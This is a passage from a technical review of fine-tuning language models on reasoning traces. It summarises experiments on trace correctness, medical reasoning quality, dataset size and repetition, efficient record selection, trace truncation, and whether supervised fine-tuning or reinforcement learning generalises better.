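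Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. A model trained on traces with words scrambled at a rate of 10% produced no traces that passed the check, yet it solved 60.1% of the 23-operation problems, compared with 58.0% for the model trained on clean traces. At a rate of 30%, accuracy fell to 27.8%. A model trained on traces swapped in from unrelated problems averaged 82% on problems of the trained lengths. It solved nearly all the shortest problems, which it could perhaps do without written steps, but only 20% of those with 15 operations. Always answering zero would score about 15%.

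*Beyond Semantics* (2025) reports that, among models trained from scratch on another kind of checkable problem, those trained on irrelevant traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and did better on unfamiliar tasks. The iGSM results suggest that this does not hold in general, especially when a problem needs many dependent steps. Neither experiment closely matches SFT on a pretrained model, which has already learned a great deal about how arguments work.

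### Better medical answers, worse medical reasoning

Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, found that Qwen3-8B answered medical questions more accurately after fine-tuning on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-V3.2, but its written reasoning got worse. They had DeepSeek-V3.2 write two traces for each of 10,178 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and kept traces that ended in the correct option. When DeepSeek-V3.2 kept failing, they showed it the answer and asked it to reason towards it. These answer-guided traces made up 4.3% of the 20,356 used for fine-tuning.

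The audit used two traces per test question, one from the student before training and one from after, each split into steps. A judging model, Kimi-K2.6, received the question, the correct answer and one step at a time. Its task was to decide only whether the step contained a factual error, ignoring tone and confidence. Two clinicians separately judged a sample of 450 steps without knowing which model had written them.

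| Measure | Before training | After training | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, one response per question | 72.9% | 76.3% | – |
| Correct answers, majority vote of 64 responses | 74.7% | 84.1% | – |
| Steps with an error, all 1,273 questions | 30.6% | 50.3% | 17.3% |
| Steps with an error, 784 questions that both versions got right | 22.1% | 37.5% | – |
| Steps with an error, clinician 1 | 22.8% | 35.8% | 4.4% |
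| Steps with an error, clinician 2 | 23.7% | 36.6% | 8.3% |

In one example, both versions of the student choose the correct option, but the trained one confuses an impaired ability to dilute urine with an impaired ability to concentrate it. The comparison on the 784 questions shows that the extra errors don't all come from traces with wrong answers. An answer check would have accepted every trace in this comparison, even though more than a third of the judged steps in the trained student's traces contained an error.

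A step counts as wrong if any claim in it is wrong, so 50.3% does not mean that half of the student's medical claims are false. The increase is more reliable than the exact percentages, which depend on the judge. It appeared with every judge and remained when the judge could not see the correct answer (28.8% to 46.2%) and when a model rewrote each version's steps in the other's style. The clinicians found a gap of about 13 points.

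The teacher's steps were much more accurate than the student's, so the student can't simply have copied the teacher's errors. Jiang and colleagues argue that the student learned to write like an expert without having the knowledge to support each claim. Choosing a better answer required much less knowledge. With majority voting, training turned 159 wrong answers into right ones, and in 123 of those cases the correct option had already been the untrained model's second choice, so a small shift towards it was enough to win the vote. Choosing an option did not test the claims in the reasoning that led to it.

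The answer-hinted traces made up less than a twentieth of the data but accounted for about a quarter of the increase in step errors. On 500 questions, the average increase was 16.0 points with them and 11.8 points without them. This disproportionate effect is a good reason to be wary of STaR's rationalisation when people will read the resulting traces.

The same pattern appeared in Llama-3.1-8B and, more weakly, in Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. It did not appear in Mistral-7B, which started with much lower accuracy. Mistral-7B's correct answers rose from 48.6% to 67.6%, and its step errors fell from 56.5% to 49.1%. On school science questions, where the explanations are short and closely tied to the answer, Qwen3-8B's step errors hardly changed. The risk seems greatest when the student model is good enough to imitate expert explanations and checking the answer leaves much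 of the explanation unchecked.

### Can a developer measure quality before training?

Auditing the steps in reasoning traces takes a lot of resources, and training a model to test each dataset takes even more. In *What properties of reasoning supervision are associated with improved downstream model quality?* (May 2026), Langner, Pihulski and colleagues looked for measurable properties of traces that would predict the trained model's accuracy. They translated a reasoning dataset into Polish, filtered it to 22,571 records, and had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite the traces in three ways without changing the prompts or final answers.

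"Detailed" traces are the unchanged translation. "Summarized" traces keep only the essential logic. "BabyThink" traces keep the order of the argument but use childlike language and replace details and calculations with vague filler. "Lengthy" traces keep the logic but use many more words. A judging model rated the validity of the steps in 1,000 records from each version. The last two columns give the accuracy of two Polish models on a Polish reasoning test.

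| Version | Average trace length in tokens | Valid steps | PLLuM-8B | Bielik-11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 31.6% | 62.4% |
| Detailed | 2,613 | 94.3% | 37.4% | 67.1% |
| Summarized | 399 | 87.3% | 35.2% | 52.9% |
| BabyThink | 3,729 | 65.8% | 30.5% | 49.7% |
| Lengthy | 9,930 | 95.2% | 30.9% | 70.1% |

The rewritten versions are more informative than the correlations. Bielik's accuracy on the mathematics questions fell from 59.3% to 28.5% with BabyThink, which keeps the shape of the reasoning but removes the substance, and to 27.6% with Summarized, which keeps the main logic but removes most of the working. The content of the traces therefore matters, and even student models that tolerate scattered wrong digits may learn badly from traces with no real calculations.

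Langner and colleagues also report that different properties predict success for the two models. For PLLuM, the best predictor was how closely the trace's meaning matched the question's, with an average rank correlation of 0.75. For Bielik, redundancy (how far software could compress the text) had a correlation of 1.0 with accuracy on a hard English reasoning test. They conclude that smaller models need direct, relevant traces, while larger ones benefit from repetition.

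The evidence for this is weak, because each correlation compares only four datasets. Four items can appear in 24 orders, so a measure has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the order of the scores perfectly even if it is unrelated to them. Langner and colleagues compared nine measures with many test scores, which makes a few perfect matches likely. Some measures, such as validity and coherence, can't be distinguished because they rank the four datasets in the same order and so have identical correlations.

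Besides size, the two models differ in family and in learning rate, which was almost six times as high for PLLuM as for Bielik. The average Lengthy record was also longer than the training limit of 8,192 tokens. If the software cut the records to fit, many lost their outputs. That might explain why PLLuM did so badly with them, though Bielik did well under the same limit. Yu and colleagues raise a similar problem with research on reasoning data more widely. Longer traces usually differ in structure, difficulty or teacher as well, so it is hard to tell what causes a correlation with length.

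### Choosing a check to suit the use

For a developer who wants only higher scores on problems with checkable answers, coherent traces with enough real working matter most. Correct outputs are still worth having, but the experiments give little reason to discard every long, mostly sound trace that ends in a mistake. A quick test on the intended student model is a safer guide than a general measure of trace quality.

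The individual steps of a reasoning trace need checking if a doctor or student will read it as an explanation or if it will train another model, because the medical audit shows that answers can become more accurate while the steps become much less reliable. If a developer kept the medical student model's correct answers as new records, the next model would train on steps with far more errors than the original teacher's. The audit did not include training such a model, so the size of the harm is unknown. The iGSM and wrong-answer experiments suggest that its test scores might not suffer much, but its explanations probably would.

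Checking steps can also improve accuracy. Yu and colleagues cite work in which selecting records whose steps were relevant and followed from one another gave better results than checking only the final answers. But they also cite evidence that keeping some errors may help a model learn to check its work and backtrack, so a filter that rejects every false step would go too far. "12 − 5 = 8" is a bad step if it goes uncorrected, but if the next line is "Wait, that should be 7", deleting the error removes the reason for the correction.

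## Number, difficulty and repetition of examples

Results from 2025 seem to conflict on how many records are needed. Muennighoff and colleagues turned an ordinary instruction-tuned model into a strong reasoner with the 1,000 records of s1, and Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, did so with 817. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Open Thoughts*, found that scores kept rising as they added records, and they built a dataset of 1.2 million. Newer models have overtaken the models from all three papers.

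### How the small datasets were chosen

To choose 1,000 training records for s1, Muennighoff and colleagues removed badly formatted records and questions that ordinary Qwen models could already answer. They used a model to sort the rest by subject, then sampled across subjects, favoring long traces. Choosing 1,000 records at random, by length alone or by variety alone gave AIME 2024 scores around 30% lower on average than this method. Training on all 59,029 original records brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000.

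To build LIMO, Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They discarded those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems on which DeepSeek-R1 and other reasoning models also had a low success rate. The solutions came from people and several models. Unlike s1, LIMO includes only solutions with a correct final answer. The researchers read the solutions together and decided that the good ones had more detail at the difficult steps, gradual explanation and very frequent checking. They then used fixed rules and a model to select solutions by these criteria.

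Fine-tuning on the 817 records raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's score on AIME 2024 from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same model reached 50.2% after training on OpenThoughts-114k, an earlier OpenThoughts dataset with 114,000 records. This comparison may be unfair to the larger dataset. After training on it, the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 42.9% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, which was lower than before training. Guha and colleagues' own 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.1% on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of that set, after training on the same records. The two tests may not have used identical questions, but a much larger model should have done better.

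To test the effect of difficulty, Ye and colleagues made three sets of 500 problems, all with solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. The first set had easy problems from MATH (a collection of competition questions), the second had harder MATH problems, and the third had past AIME problems. Changing only the problems raised the score on AIME 2024 by about 16 points, to 51.5%. Past AIME problems resemble the test, but that set also gave the best result on MATH problems, at 91.2%. Harder problems have longer traces, so the three sets contained different amounts of text, which could explain some of the gain.

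The starting model mattered even more. Qwen1.5-32B-Chat has the same size and architecture as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, but its pretraining in mathematics and code was weaker. After training on the LIMO records, it scored 10.0% on AIME 2024, less than Qwen2.5 scored without that training. Ye and colleagues conclude that a few records can bring out reasoning only if the model already gained the knowledge in pretraining. The experiment supports this, although it compares only two models.

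### The six stages of OpenThoughts3

Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 experiments to decide how to build the OpenThoughts3 dataset. They divided the work into six stages and compared several options at each. For each option, they built a dataset of 31,600 records, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on it, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science. They usually carried the highest-scoring option into the next stage.

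| Stage | Options compared | Main result | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Question sources | 27 sources for code, 21 for mathematics, 14 for science | The best and worst code sources were 17.2 points apart | The top-scoring sources |
| 2. Mixing | The best 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 sources | For code, 41.3% with two sources and 36.4% with 16 | One source for mathematics, two each for code and science |
| 3. Question filters | Difficulty ratings, length of a model's reply, older text classifiers and others | The best filters beat random choice by about 4 points for mathematics and 6 for code | Difficulty for code, reply length for mathematics and science |
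| 4. Duplicates and repeated answers | 1, 4 or 16 answers per question, with or without removal of duplicate questions | Mostly small differences | 16 answers per question |
| 5. Answer filters | Checking by a model, removal of long paragraphs, shortest answers and others | No filter clearly beat keeping everything | No filter |
| 6. Teacher | DeepSeek-R1, QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus | QwQ-32B was best | QwQ-32B |

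Whether people or models wrote the questions made little difference. On mathematics tests, the best model-written source gave 58.8% and the best human-written source 58.5%. Each source added to the mix ranked lower than the ones before it, so mixing increased variety but lowered quality. The mixing result therefore doesn't isolate the effect of variety; it shows that the loss of quality outweighed any benefit from variety.

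Both successful question filters measure difficulty in some way. For code, the filter kept the questions that GPT-4o-mini rated hardest. For mathematics and science, it kept the questions to which a model gave the longest answers. These filters need only a short model response to each question, so they take much less compute than generating a full trace and discarding it.

With 16 answers per question, a dataset of 31,600 records covers about 1,975 questions. In science, a model trained on such a dataset scored 36.2%, compared with 35.0% when every record had a different question (both after removal of exact duplicates). A dataset can therefore have many traces but fairly few questions, so OpenThoughts3 differs less from the small datasets than its number of records suggests. In mathematics, four answers per question gave the best score, but Guha and colleagues chose 16 because it let them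 build a larger dataset from the same questions.

To test answer filters, one project generated 63,200 answers and kept half. In mathematics, the model scored 41.6% when trained on a random half, 40.0% on a half that GPT had verified, and 41.9% on all 63,200. Doubling the number of records therefore added only 0.3 points over the random half, less than the margin of error, even though the project's main argument is that more data helps.

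QwQ-32B was the best teacher, although DeepSeek-R1 itself scored 8 to 23 points higher on three of the tests. Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus was far behind both. Yang and colleagues compared 11 teachers and got a similar result. But Guha and colleagues had chosen their sources and filters in earlier stages, using answers from DeepSeek-R1, before they replaced it as the teacher, so a different order of experiments might have led to a different recipe.

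### From 316 records to 1.2 million

Guha and colleagues measured the effect of dataset size by training on between 316 and 31,600 records. Scores in mathematics and programming rose with size, and better sources, question filters and teachers raised them further. They then built the full dataset, which has 850,000 records for mathematics, 250,000 for code and 100,000 for science. The table compares the resulting model with its predecessors, all of which have 7 billion parameters.

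| Model | Records | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | About 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% |

The way the dataset was built changed as the dataset grew. Between the last two models, the number of records grew by only a fifth, but the AIME 2025 score rose by 14.6 points, so most of the gain probably came from better questions and a better teacher.

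Guha and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on OpenThoughts3, LIMO and s1.1, a later version of s1. OpenThoughts3 gave better results across a range of dataset sizes on AIME 2025, GPQA Diamond and a programming test. The programming test is a poor measure of LIMO, which contains only mathematics, but the AIME result is a fair challenge to the claim that a thousand records are enough.

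### Equal updates, different numbers of passes

Part of the conflict comes from differences in the starting models. The main s1 and LIMO results come from a model with 32 billion parameters, while OpenThoughts3 was developed on one with 7 billion. A larger, better-trained model can do more with a few records, so each claim could be true for the model it was tested on.

The number of passes through the data also differed. Muennighoff and colleagues made 5 passes, while Ye and colleagues made 15 over the 817 records used to train LIMO, or 12,255 examples counting repeats. The Olmo 3 developers made two passes over more than two million records. Developers of early language models mostly pretrained with a single pass, and a later rule of thumb allowed about four. *Train Smarter, Not Longer* (2026) notes that Microsoft's Phi-4 still gained from up to 12 passes over synthetic text, and suggests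 that a single pass suits huge collections of web text better than small, carefully chosen datasets.

In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) varied the number of records independently of the amount of training. They used one record per update, so 51,200 updates could mean one pass over 51,200 records or 128 passes over 400. Each run started from the same base model. They chose the learning rate that worked best for a single pass over the largest dataset, which should have favoured the single pass.

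Training repeatedly on a small set of records worked much better than training once on a large set. Olmo3-7B averaged 17% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after one pass over 51,200 records, and 39% after 32 passes over 1,600. Even 128 passes over 400 records gave scores 12 to 26 points higher than the single pass on the three tests. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models also did much better with several passes than with one.

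A second experiment shows how the rival claims can be reconciled. Kopiczko and colleagues trained Olmo3-7B on mathematics traces from Qwen3-8B for either 6,400 or 25,600 updates. The table gives the average score on the same three tests, with the number of different records in brackets.

| Passes | 6,400 updates | 25,600 updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.6% (6,400) | 13.3% (25,600) |
| 2 | 17.3% (3,200) | 18.5% (12,800) |
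| 4 | 22.1% (1,600) | 24.1% (6,400) |
| 8 | 25.4% (800) | 33.3% (3,200) |
| 16 | 26.1% (400) | 35.5% (1,600) |
| 32 | 24.5% (200) | 30.1% (800) |

Repeating a smaller set for the same amount of training (down each column) improves the score up to 16 passes. Using four times as many records for the same number of passes (across each row) always improves it. At 16 passes, for example, going from 400 to 1,600 records adds 9.4 points.

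More records therefore help when a developer has enough compute to repeat them, but spreading a small training budget over many records wastes much of it. The benefit also depends on the teacher. With traces from the much weaker Qwen3-0.6B, the same fourfold increase at 16 passes raised the score only from 20.6% to 20.8%. None of these runs used nearly as many records as OpenThoughts3, so they don't show how many passes are best for a million records.

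### When to stop repeating

Kopiczko and colleagues propose token accuracy as a simple signal for when to stop training. They measured it during training as the share of tokens in the training responses that the model ranked as most likely. The next table gives token accuracy and the average test score for two models, with 51,200 updates in every row.

| Passes | Records | Olmo3-7B: token accuracy | Olmo3-7B: test score | Qwen3-4B: token accuracy | Qwen3-4B: test score |
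|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51,200 | 75.7% | 17.2% | 76.6% | 8.4% |
| 4 | 12,800 | 84.1% | 27.6% | 88.5% | 21.8% |
| 8 | 6,400 | 92.2% | 36.5% | 96.1% | 29.1% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 98.0% | 38.5% | 99.9% | 25.7% |
| 32 | 1,600 | 100.0% | 38.8% | 100.0% | 22.9% |
| 128 | 400 | 100.0% | 38.4% | 100.0% | 12.4% |

Olmo's score levelled off once the model had nearly memorised the records. Qwen3-4B did best at 96.1% and then got much worse, so stopping a little before full memorisation is safer. The later rows contain fewer records, which may explain some of Qwen's decline.

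Developers often stop training when the loss on held-out records begins to rise, because this suggests that the model is memorising its training data instead of learning something general. Here that rule would have stopped training too early, because Olmo's test scores were still improving while its held-out loss rose substantially. Repeating 200 records also damaged Olmo's general knowledge less than an equal number of updates on new records, as measured by accuracy on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects.

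Much of the improvement came from models learning to finish their responses. Models trained with one pass finished only 24% of their responses within the limit of 30,000 tokens, compared with about 89% after 32 passes. On GPQA, Olmo finished 244 of 792 responses after one pass, 105 of them correct, and 781 after 16 passes, 317 of them correct. The share of finished responses that were correct fell slightly, from 43% to 41%. The one-pass model may have finished mainly the easier questions, so its reasoning may still have been worse, but these results are little evidence that repetition improved reasoning on this test.

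Kopiczko and colleagues trained only base models, which have to learn the whole format from the records. An instruction-tuned model that already finishes its responses might gain less from repetition, though LIMO's success with 15 passes suggests that such a model still tolerates a lot of it.

Nobody has yet explained why repetition works so well. The benefit can't come simply from seeing more examples of how to finish, because 128 passes over 400 records contain as many endings as one pass over 51,200. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition makes the model confident in abilities it already had, but they call the mechanism an open problem. They also found that repeated traces with wrong answers worked about as well as repeated correct ones, possibly because the wrong ones came from harder problems.

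### Choosing records from their first tokens

If a small set of examples can have a large effect, choosing them well matters more. The usual method is expensive because a developer generates many long traces and then uses another model to judge their difficulty and variety. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early* that the first part of a trace is often enough to choose examples.

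The TEMP method measures difficulty from the first 100 tokens, where a reasoning model usually restates the problem. The student's ordinary loss on these tokens separates easy and hard problems poorly, so TEMP adds random noise to the student's weights until the loss is two to three times as high. With the noise added, problems that another model had rated as hard tend to have higher loss. TEMP then splits the records from each source into two groups by loss and discards the group with lower loss.

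For variety, TEMP looks for records that would change the student in different ways. Two records with nearly the same gradient are largely redundant, but computing gradients over long traces is slow. TEMP instead compares the records' losses on the first 1,000 tokens at several altered versions of the student. Let f be the difference between the losses of two records. If f lies between −δ and δ at two versions of the student a distance ε apart, its average slope between them can't exceed:

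`2δ / ε`

The slope of f is the difference between the two records' gradients in that direction. If the loss doesn't curve too sharply, the gradients also stay close at nearby points. TEMP therefore groups records with similar losses at all the versions and takes a few from each group, giving priority to those whose loss rises most as the changes to the student get larger.

Jin and colleagues used TEMP to choose 1,000 records from a medical dataset of 23,493. TEMP beat the next-best method by 1.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 points with Llama-3.1-8B. Removing its parts one after another lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 54.1%. The variety step accounted for 1.2 points of the loss and the difficulty filter for 0.9. TEMP selects for variety within each source and doesn't have to add weaker sources to get it, so this result is consistent with the OpenThoughts result on mixing.

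On a mathematics dataset, TEMP processed 91% fewer tokens than methods that read whole traces. But the full traces already existed, and TEMP requires a version of the student that has been fine-tuned on similar data. Results were worse when that version had much less training. The 91% figure therefore excludes a large part of the work for a developer starting from nothing.

### Predicting quality before writing the trace

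Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Weeks to Hours*, removed both requirements with a later method, SFTProbe. It works in this order:

1. Several possible teachers rephrase a sample of problems. The teacher whose wording gives the student the lowest loss gets the job.
2. The teacher writes the first 100 tokens of a trace for every problem, and SFTProbe discards the easier problems.
3. The teacher continues to 1,000 tokens for the rest, and SFTProbe groups them by their losses at altered versions of the student.
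4. SFTProbe samples from the groups, and the teacher writes full traces only for the selected problems.

To find useful ways of altering the student, SFTProbe briefly trains a small set of added weights on a few complete traces. A few hundred updates are enough. It then moves the student in each of the directions that this training found. The size of the move involves a compromise. A longer move makes 2δ/ε smaller, but it gives the loss more room to curve. If c is the maximum curvature in a direction, the part of the bound that depends on the distance is:

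`2δ / ε + cε / 2`

The bound is smallest at ε = 2√(δ/c), so the best step is longer in flatter directions. In practice, SFTProbe moves further out until the loss curve stops bending upwards. The bound covers only how similar two records' gradients are, and doesn't guarantee that a varied selection of records will produce a better student model.

A student trained on 5,000 mathematics records matched OpenThinker-7B, whose training data included 89,000. Jin and colleagues report that this took 53 times less computation, and that a student trained on 7,500 records beat OpenThinker-7B by 2.5 points. Some of this advantage probably comes from the teacher, because SFTProbe used QwQ-32B, which Guha and colleagues had already found to be a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, the model used for the older OpenThinker dataset. OpenThinker-7B is also two generations behind OpenThinker3-7B, so the result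 doesn't show that 5,000 records can replace the 1.2 million used to train the newer model.

In the medical experiment, training on 1,000 records selected with SFTProbe came within 0.6 points of training on the full dataset. This closed 76% of the gap between a random 1,000 records and the full set, so the random records were only about 2.5 points behind. Careful selection helped, but a thousand records chosen at random already gave most of the benefit of the larger dataset.

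The test for choosing a teacher is less convincing. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, teachers whose wording was less familiar produced worse students, but the experiments used only 1,000 problems. The gpt-oss results in Li and colleagues' much larger comparison suggest the opposite.

### Training on the beginning and end of a trace

A developer can also shorten each record. Hwang, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, removed the middle of every long trace and joined the beginning to the end. They compared this with using full traces and with keeping only one end. The table gives average scores on AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and a set of MATH problems.

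| Student and dataset | Full trace | Beginning only | End only | Beginning and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, s1.1 | 73.5% | 73.7% | 71.8% | 75.2% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, s1.1 | 63.9% | 61.0% | 57.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, 100,000 OpenThoughts3 records | 65.8% | 62.2% | 59.9% | 67.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, 100,000 OpenThoughts3 records | 59.0% | 58.2% | 52.7% | 60.0% |

Removing the middle of the traces did no harm in any of the four comparisons. The evidence that it helps is weaker, because the gains are only 0.6 to 1.7 points and may have another cause in the s1.1 experiments. In those experiments, software cut full traces at 20,000 tokens, so the longest ones lost their endings. Shortening the middle would have saved some of those endings.

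Scores depend heavily on where the traces are cut. Removing steps at random, instead of making a single cut, lowered the score of Qwen3-8B-Base on s1.1 from 63.9% to 58.2%. When Claude compressed the traces, the score of the 32-billion-parameter model fell from 73.5% to 60.1%, which is further evidence that summaries make poor training traces. Scattered cuts and rewriting disturb the reasoning throughout, while a single cut leaves two long passages intact.

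Hwang and colleagues argue that the middle of a reasoning trace is largely redundant. When a model writes its output, it pays most attention to the beginning and end of the trace, and deleting part of the middle changes the output least. This is good evidence about what a model needs to write an answer it has already reached, but weaker evidence about what a student needs to learn how to search for one, since failed attempts and changes of approach often occur in the middle. The training results support the method better, though they cover a fairly light cut of about 20% of the tokens across each dataset. The cut reduces the compute needed for training but not for generating the traces, because the teacher still has to write each one in full.

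## Imitation, generalisation and reinforcement learning

Higher scores after SFT may come from a method that the student can use elsewhere, or from habits that work only on prompts like those in the records. A popular slogan says that SFT memorises and RL generalises. The argument for it has four premises:

1. SFT makes the student fit the text in the records.
2. A person or another model usually wrote that text, so it differs from what the student would write.
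3. In use, the student makes small errors that lead it into situations the records never cover, where it makes more errors.
4. RL trains the student on its own attempts, so it meets those situations during training.

### The experiments behind the slogan

The slogan comes from *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (January 2025), in which Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on two tasks, then tested it under changed rules. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions, then had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule. SFT and RL used equal computation and started from the same checkpoint, which had already undergone some SFT.

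| Task under the changed rule | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Card game, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text (correct steps) | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images (correct steps) | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The harm from more SFT is clearer than the benefit of RL, at least in the card game. RL also included a program that checked each answer and let the model revise it. Under the changed rule, RL improved performance on the text card game by 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking, but by only 0.5 with one round.

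### Does fitting the text mean memorising it?

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, repeated the card-game experiment and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models on the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. The success rate usually fell to almost zero.

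They then kept the new instructions in the prompt but scored the responses by the old commands. Success in Sokoban returned to nearly its original level. The models could still solve the puzzles, but they had learned to ignore an instruction that never changed during training.

Lin and colleagues fixed much of this by varying the prompts. Each Sokoban record used four random words for the moves and defined them in the prompt, so the model had to read the definitions. Harder puzzles, with larger grids or more boxes, also required reasoning traces in the records. With both changes, SFT matched or beat RL on these tasks. However, the traces came from a model that Lin and colleagues had first trained with RL on each task, so SFT still relied on RL to find good solutions.

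Supervised fine-tuning fits the student to the given text, but that doesn't imply that the student memorises it. Which features the student learns to ignore depends on what stays the same across the records.

### Does it matter who wrote the text?

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task. RL raised its average on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct response per problem did worse than RL, whether the responses came from a larger model (Qwen3-14B) or from the RL-trained Qwen2.5-7B. The RL-trained model's responses gave better results than the larger model's, which supports the premise about unfamiliar text. But a mixture with 30% from the larger model did better still, so the most familiar text did not give the best results.

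Formatting may explain some of the gap. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, the model trained on Qwen3-14B's responses scored 1.1%, far below random guessing. The marking software probably failed to recognise many of its answers.

SFT had also used much less data than RL in the comparison. RL had used eight attempts per problem, so Hou and colleagues built SFT datasets of about 138,000 responses, including about 98,000 with wrong answers. SFT then generalised about as well as RL, and better when 90% of the responses came from the RL-trained copy and 10% from Qwen3-14B. Hou and colleagues think SFT improved because the larger datasets included more of the rare solution methods. This is good evidence against the slogan, but it isn't good evidence for skipping RL, because an RL-trained model wrote most of the best dataset.

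### Do small errors build up?

Shenfeld and colleagues trace the premise about errors to a 2011 result on imitation learning. If a student makes an error at one token in a thousand and can never recover, the chance that a 2,000-token response contains no errors is 0.999^2000, or about 14%. If the student corrects nine errors out of ten, the chance that the response contains no uncorrected errors is about 82%. The premise is therefore strongest for records that contain only solutions without mistakes. Reasoning traces often include mistakes and corrections, so a student can learn some recovery from them.

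Shenfeld and colleagues compared training a student on its own responses, with guidance from a teacher, to training it on stored responses from the same teacher. The student learned more from its own guided responses on a task about choosing software tools. This supports on-policy training, but the comparison covers one task and doesn't measure whether errors built up.

### Do the student's own attempts make RL generalise better?

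In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems with SFT and with GRPO. SFT produced higher scores in mathematics (66.0% against 19.7% on AIME 2024), and also in programming (55.1% against 44.0%) and science (63.3% against 51.2%).

The comparison was uneven, because SFT used traces from a stronger model, Qwen3-32B, and the two methods used different amounts of computation. The use of a stronger model also points to a limit of RL. Training on its own attempts exposes a student to its mistakes, but doesn't give it solutions that it never finds. SFT can also use the student's own attempts. When it trains on newly sampled, accepted responses, its update on each prompt has the same direction as the basic RL update.

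### When SFT transfers: the April 2026 analysis

In their main experiments, Ren and colleagues examined when SFT on mathematics helps with other tasks. They started from base models, mainly Qwen3 with 14 and 8 billion parameters and InternLM2.5 with 20 billion. The standard dataset had 20,480 records, with traces from Qwen3-32B and verified answers. Training made eight passes over the dataset, or 640 updates of 256 records each. The table gives averages over three runs with the 14-billion-parameter model. LiveCodeBench tests programming, and IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

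| Test | Before training | 20 updates | 80 updates (one pass) | 640 updates (eight passes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.7% | 24.3% | 48.3% | 66.0% |
| MATH-500 | 77.8% | 68.2% | 90.6% | 95.3% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.5% | 15.5% | 42.0% | 54.5% |
| GPQA Diamond | 41.8% | 29.3% | 46.1% | 63.4% |
| IFEval | 64.2% | 35.6% | 58.2% | 68.4% |
| Average GPQA response, in tokens | 1,000 | 23,300 | 17,000 | 9,000 |

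Most scores fell sharply at first, then recovered and passed their starting point. A developer who stopped after one pass would have concluded, as some earlier studies did, that mathematics training harmed instruction following. Early responses were very long, which suggests that many reached the 32,768-token limit without an answer. The student had learned to produce long responses with repeated revisions before it learned to reach a conclusion.

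The pattern also appeared with traces from DeepSeek-R1, with programming records and with a constant learning rate. But recovery was not universal. An 8-billion-parameter Granite model's AIME score rose from 36.3% to 54.7%, while its IFEval score fell from 55.2% to 42.3%. Training for too long, with sixteen passes at twice the usual learning rate and no reduction in the rate over time, eventually lowered scores even in mathematics.

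### Verified traces and a toy game

Ren and colleagues then tried three other versions of the records. The first removed the traces and kept the worked solutions in the outputs. The second used human-written solutions to the same problems, taken from NuminaMath, a public collection in which solutions are often short or skip steps. The third used long traces about Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The table gives results from one run of the 14-billion-parameter model for each version.

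| Training records | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Mathematics with verified long traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without traces | 17.0% | 40.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Human-written solutions | 14.0% | 20.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Countdown with long traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

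Long traces brought most of the improvement in reasoning, though the model followed instructions slightly better without them. Ren and colleagues attribute the drop in programming performance to the poor quality of the human solutions. Style may matter too, because a model from the student's own family wrote the better solutions.

The most surprising result is that training on traces about Countdown, a simple number game, improved contest mathematics far more than training on real mathematics solutions without traces. The student seems to have learned procedures such as trying an option, checking it and going back. But the traces also gave it much more text to train on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of those procedures.

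### The strength of the starting model

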